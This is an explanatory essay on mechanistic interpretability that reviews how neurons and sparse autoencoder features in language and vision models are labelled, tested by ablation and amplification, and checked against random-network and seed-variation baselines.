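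VocabProj takes a single matrix multiplication and needs no probe data, but it leaves out everything that later layers do with the neuron's output, which is probably why it works less well in early layers. The second method, TokenChange, includes those later effects by fixing the neuron at a high value while the model processes 32 random passages, and recording which tokens become more or less likely. However, it needs this small probe dataset, and other passages might give different results.

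The group compared these methods with the usual approach of describing the inputs that activate a neuron most. They tested 2,560 neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, along with learned features in Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and GPT-2 small. A description passed the input test if sentences written to fit it activated the neuron more, on average, than neutral sentences. For the output test, the group separately amplified the neuron and two random others while the model wrote text. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

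Input-based descriptions did better on the input test and output-based descriptions did better on the output test, often by wide margins. This held even for descriptions chosen for their high simulation scores. Combining all three methods gave better results than any single method on the output test, and better results than all but the descriptions chosen by simulation score on the input test.

These results with newer models support the earlier finding in GPT-2 XL that a good description of a neuron's inputs can predict its effects poorly. They don't repeat the interchange experiment, because amplifying a neuron shows what it can do at unusually high values, not what it does in ordinary text. On the output test, even the better methods matched the right text only about 45% to 50% of the time for neurons and features in MLP layers, the same kind of layer that GPT-4 described in GPT-2 XL.

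The researchers compared input and output descriptions for 100 features that had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar in 41% of pairs. In 23%, the output description was a broader version of the input one, in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection. That last share could well be higher among features that failed a test.

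Output-based descriptions rely on the model's vocabulary, so they are poorly suited to neurons that track a word's position in a sentence. They can also fail for neurons that mainly affect other neurons, since these may not promote any recognisable group of words.

### Treating the neuron as a hypothesis

Leavitt and Morcos argue that interpretability research relies too much on intuition and should make claims that an experiment could prove wrong. As an example, they take the claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network, which is too vague for any experiment to refute. Predicting that such neurons exist is testable but weak, since they might exist without mattering to the network. A better prediction is that removing them will lower accuracy.

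The strongest hypothesis is that selectivity in single neurons is necessary. If so, removing a curve neuron should reduce accuracy on images with curves, by an amount that depends on how selective the neuron is. The rival hypothesis is that the network represents curves across many neurons, so removing the best direction for curves, a weighted mixture of neurons, should reduce accuracy more than removing any single neuron. An experiment could distinguish between these hypotheses, but a gallery of curved objects that activate the neuron is consistent with both.

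Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether networks need selective units by penalising class selectivity during training. The penalised networks performed about as well as ordinary ones, and sometimes better. This shows that networks can learn to do without selective units, but an existing classifier that has a snow unit may still depend heavily on it.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, treat any claim that a computation takes place in single neurons, in groups or in larger circuits as a hypothesis that needs evidence from more than one level. After finding a selective neuron, an analyst should check whether the rest of the layer can do the same job without it. After finding a pattern across a whole layer, the analyst should check whether a few neurons are enough to produce it.

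They also distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If removing the snow unit lowers the network's accuracy on ski resorts, the unit is causally relevant. To show that it supplies evidence of snow, the analyst needs predictions that don't follow from other explanations. For example, removing the unit should also lower accuracy on other snowy scenes, but not on deserts, and only slightly on ski resorts photographed in summer.

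### When other neurons compensate

Ablation can miss a neuron's role if other neurons do the same job. Suppose either of two neurons is enough for a network to recognise horses. Removing one costs nothing, but removing both lowers accuracy on horses by 40 points. If Δ is the drop in accuracy, the interaction between neurons i and j is

I(i, j) = Δ(i and j removed) − Δ(i removed) − Δ(j removed)

which here is 40 − 0 − 0 = 40. An analyst who tested the neurons one at a time would conclude that neither matters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses a more thorough design, which takes 12 neurons and measures the effect of all 4,096 possible subsets. Half of the 12 are the neurons with the strongest individual effects. The others come from a separate estimate, so that neurons that look weak alone still have a chance. The number of subsets doubles with each added neuron,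 so testing 20 neurons in this way would take about a million measurements.

The rest of the network can also adjust after an ablation. Hu and colleagues cite work showing that when attention heads (components that move information between words) are removed, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies between inputs. They also describe an example from neuroscience where the immediate effect exaggerated a brain region's importance. Temporarily silencing the region disrupts a zebra finch's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to it. So a neuron may matter even if ablating it has little effect, and a large effect doesn't prove that its label is right.

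An input description can be useful even if the neuron doesn't affect the network's output. For example, someone using Bau and colleagues' "airplane" unit as a detector only needs to know when it is active. A hospital could also flag scans that carry another hospital's markings by using a neuron that reliably tracks them. But if the hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia model relies on the markings, it has to intervene, and removing that one neuron isn't enough because others may carry the same information.

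## Are sparse autoencoder features interpreted more reliably than neurons?

Neuron labels may be unreliable because the neuron is the wrong thing to label. If a neuron responds to both horses and songs, no single label can be right, however carefully the analyst chooses the probe data, the vocabulary and the score. Researchers who take this view instead label "features", which are directions in a layer's activation space. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), learns these directions from the first network's activations.

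### More concepts than neurons

Gemma-2 2B, a small language model from Google, has about 240,000 neurons and learned from about 2 trillion tokens of text, so it probably stores more facts than it has neurons. It can do this if each concept has its own direction in the space of neuron activations and the directions overlap a little, which researchers call superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons but has to represent three concepts. It can give them three directions, 120 degrees apart:

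| Input contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1 | 0 |
| Songs | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later layer reads off a concept by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that concept's row, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. An input about songs gives 1 for songs and 0 for the other two concepts, which is correct even though neuron 1 reacts to all three. An input about horses and songs gives 0.5 for each, which is too low but still identifies the right concepts. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every reading is 0. Superposition therefore works only if most concepts are absent most of the time.

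A layer can have polysemantic neurons without using superposition. For example, a layer with two neurons and only two concepts could represent horses as (1, 1) and songs as (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the layer has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns a layer's activations, h, into a longer list of feature values, f, and then tries to rebuild h from that list:

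f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The function σ sets small values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and f says how much of each direction to add. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction error, and ‖f‖₀ is the number of non-zero features, so each active feature adds λ to the loss. In the example above, describing an input about songs takes two non-zero neurons, but only one feature if that feature points in the direction for songs. The penalty therefore favours features that point in the concepts' own directions. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the feature values instead, and others, called TopK SAEs, keep only the k largest values.

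The analyst still has to label each SAE feature from the inputs that activate it, so all the earlier choices remain. The SAE also adds new ones, including the number of features, the sparsity penalty and the random starting weights.

### The case for features

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared features and neurons in two Gemma-2 models, using simple facts such as the official language of a region. Features had an average interpretability score of about 0.6, roughly four times the average for neurons. To compute this score, a small version of the simulation score, GPT-4o mini interpreted each unit from the three facts, out of 20, that activated it most. It then predicted the unit's activations on six new facts, three that activated it strongly and three chosen at random.

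With only six data points, the score is unreliable for any one feature, because two unrelated lists of six numbers have a correlation above 0.4 or below −0.4 about 43% of the time. An average over many features is much steadier. But scoring on a mix of top and random inputs often fails to penalise descriptions that are too broad.

The test may favour features too. The SAE forces most of its features to be exactly zero on most inputs, so a model can get a high correlation by identifying the three strong examples and predicting zero for the rest. A neuron is rarely exactly zero, so its activations on the random examples are harder to predict. The group also chose features by how active they were but neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, and that effect is no reason to expect a clear pattern in a neuron's inputs.

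These problems probably don't explain the whole gap. In Gemma-2 9B, SAE features scored about twice as high as directions from independent component analysis, an older statistical method. Unlike the neurons in the BERT study, they also clearly beat random directions.

Chen and colleagues also found that removing features lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of removing neurons. This comparison is less convincing because they removed each feature by replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature. Some of the drop may therefore come from reconstruction error, which removing a neuron doesn't cause. A fairer baseline would be the reconstruction with every feature left in.

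In their most practical test, they tried to delete invented private facts that they had taught the models. Editing based on features succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 65% for neurons. When they reworded the questions, success fell to about 70% for features and 25% for neurons. The feature method also did less damage to unrelated facts, but this may be partly because it changed individual weights while the neuron method deleted whole columns of them.

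*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), however, reports only a small gap in interpretability between sparse autoencoders and the model's own feed-forward layers, which it calls "key-value memories".

### Some neurons may not need replacing

Superposition doesn't require every neuron to be polysemantic. In a theory that Dravid and colleagues propose to explain why larger models share more neurons, concepts compete for a limited number of neurons. The network gives the concept of rank r an isolation s_r, which measures how strongly that concept stands out from everything else in its best neuron. It chooses these values to maximise

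Σ r^(−β) log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where N is the number of neurons, κ is a constant and β, which is greater than 1, says how quickly concepts become less important. The logarithm means that isolating an already clean concept further brings little benefit. In the solution, the number of well-isolated concepts grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. This fits the powers of 0.5 to 0.7 that the group measured, but the theory could have fitted any power between 0 and 1.

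The theory also predicts the group's finding that neurons with a counterpart in another model become more selective as models grow. In language models, they measured selectivity by checking whether a neuron's output weights point towards just a few tokens. In vision models, they used GPT-5.4 to classify whether a single visual feature explained each neuron's 20 most activating images, which were shown with heat maps. As the vision models grew, the share of neurons that passed this test rose among those with a counterpart and fell among the others.

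To check this judge, the group asked it to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the task was fairly easy, because the five activating images ranked just below the neuron's top 20 and the other five came from the bottom half of its range. The task also didn't test how well the judge decides whether a neuron has one meaning or several. That decision depends on how broad a concept can be, since a neuron for cats and dogs has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a concept and two if it doesn't. GPT-5.4 also accepted fewer neurons when it saw more images, but the gap between matched and unmatched neurons remained, so the trend is more trustworthy than the percentages.

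One of the group's experiments doesn't need this judge. They took two neurons from the same layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model, that had both been labelled as JavaScript neurons based on their top examples. They used each neuron to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The neuron with a counterpart in another model had an F1 of 0.98, while the other scored 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 for random selection. So a single neuron can be an almost perfect detector, but the labelling procedure can give the same label to a nearly useless one.

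### Different seeds, different features

SAE features may change if an analyst retrains the SAE before repeating the labelling, whereas the network's neurons stay the same. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

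Features have no natural order, so the researchers paired them one to one with an algorithm that maximizes average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner when matched by encoder weights and by decoder weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of the 32,768 features were shared, and only 30% in a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still appeared in none of the other eight.

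Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared features also scored very well, so the unshared ones aren't simply noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10.

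A feature can have an accurate description and still be missing from an SAE trained with a different random seed. An auditor who finds no deception feature in one SAE might have found one in another. Some unshared features may divide the same concept differently. For example, one SAE might have a single feature for horses while another has separate features for racehorses and farm horses. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of what the model uses.

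How much the features overlap depends on the SAEs' design and training. Longer training increased the overlap, while adding more features reduced it. SAEs that penalise the sum of the feature values overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs of the former kind found that more than 90% of features were shared in GPT-2. Chen and colleagues report that their results hardly depend on the number of features, but they judged this by whether active features fell at similar positions in the feature list. The order of that list is arbitrary, so their finding is hard to interpret.

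The problem remains as of October 2026. An SAE's functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features, according to the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Good scores from a network that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They kept the average and spread of each set of weights, but nothing else from training. A language model then described 100 features per SAE. To score each description, it read passages with some words marked and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activate the feature.

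In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random and trained networks overlapped. The difference was clearer in the smallest models, as it was in earlier work on a one-layer transformer. In a stricter control, where a word got a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance, so the procedure doesn't give everything a high score.

This is probably because even a random network receives the same vector for every occurrence of "horse", and random weights don't erase this regularity. An SAE can learn a feature for the word, and the description "the word 'horse'" will predict its activations well. Inputs that are already in superposition also stay in superposition. If an input is x = Dz, where z lists a few active concepts and D holds their directions, then multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same active concepts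 in new directions.

This control shows that a good average score isn't evidence that training produced the features. A description such as "the word 'horse'" may still be accurate. SAEs may also find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly decline to claim otherwise. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

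Other measures do distinguish trained networks from random ones, including the count of matching neurons that Dravid and colleagues used. Anyone who reports an interpretability score for features or neurons should therefore also report it for a random network, and perhaps measure how many different tokens activate each unit.

### A stand-in for the model

A neuron is part of the network, but an SAE feature belongs to a separate network that only approximates it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a formal test of how good the approximation is. Take a set of activations around those for a particular sentence, including the ones its paraphrases produce. The SAE is δ-equivalent to the model on this set if, for every h in it,

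max over i of |h_i − SAE(h)_i| ≤ δ

so no single coordinate of the reconstruction is off by more than δ. They apply the same idea to transcoders, which imitate what a layer computes instead of rebuilding its activations.

Finding the smallest valid δ exactly is usually too hard, so the researchers bounded it from both sides. A search for bad cases gave a lower bound, and a verification program proved an upper bound. In GPT-2, δ was substantial in every layer, and both bounds rose in later layers, so the increase is not just the result of a loose upper bound. But the set also includes activations between those of real paraphrases, which perhaps no sentence would produce.

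They also looked for paraphrases that changed the 20 most active features, and measured the overlap (IoU) between the old and new sets:

| SAE for | One word replaced by a synonym | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.54 |

These averages over layers come from a deliberate search for harmful paraphrases, so ordinary rewording should do less damage. The instability may also come from the underlying model rather than the SAE. Replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time, and a faithful SAE should reflect such changes. Further training reduced the proven upper bound on the error for one GPT-2 layer by about 90%, yet the researchers could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features. They attributed this to the model's fragility.

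### Keep the neuron, add descriptions

Another way to handle polysemantic neurons is to keep them as the units of analysis and give each one several descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) gives a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL three descriptions: quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. It then scores how well each description fits the neuron's activations and how much the descriptions differ in meaning. Because this method doesn't use an SAE, it has no reconstruction error, and its units don't change with an SAE's random seed.

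Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use several language-model agents:

1. Collect the texts that activate the neuron most and have GPT-4o write a broad explanation.
2. Split the explanation into simple statements and group those with similar meanings.
3. Take one statement from each group and rewrite it up to five times, keeping the version that best predicts the neuron's activations on held-out text.

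Across three language models, neurons averaged between 2.2 and 5.5 descriptions each, depending on the model and layer. Rewriting raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.10. The method's scores were compared only with those of the same method without rewriting, so they don't show that several descriptions predict activations better than one good description.

The number of descriptions also doesn't show how many meanings a neuron has, because it depends on how GPT-4o phrased its explanation and how the statements happened to group. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B got three descriptions of the same idea at different levels of detail: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. For another neuron, the first explanation included words such as "calculate", but none of the six final descriptions includes them, and three of the six are about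 comment symbols in code.

An analyst needs a better reason to stop. Suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 passages that played no part in writing its descriptions, and no passage fits more than one description:

| Descriptions | Passages that fit | Fitting passages that are active | Share of active passages covered | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horses | 80 | 60 | 60% | 60/120 = 0.50 |
| Horses or songs | 120 | 85 | 85% | 85/135 = 0.63 |
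| Horses, songs or addresses | 170 | 88 | 88% | 88/182 = 0.48 |

Adding descriptions can never lower the share of active passages covered, so that measure can't show when to stop. IoU falls with the third description, which suggests keeping two. The analyst could also compare adding a real description with adding one from an unrelated neuron, and keep the real one only if it helps more.

A similar problem arises with SAEs, because someone has to decide how many features to allow. With either method, the best stopping point may leave much of the activation unexplained. If two descriptions together reach a correlation of 0.3 on new text and a third doesn't help, the analyst should report both and add that they account for only 9% of the variation in the neuron's activation.
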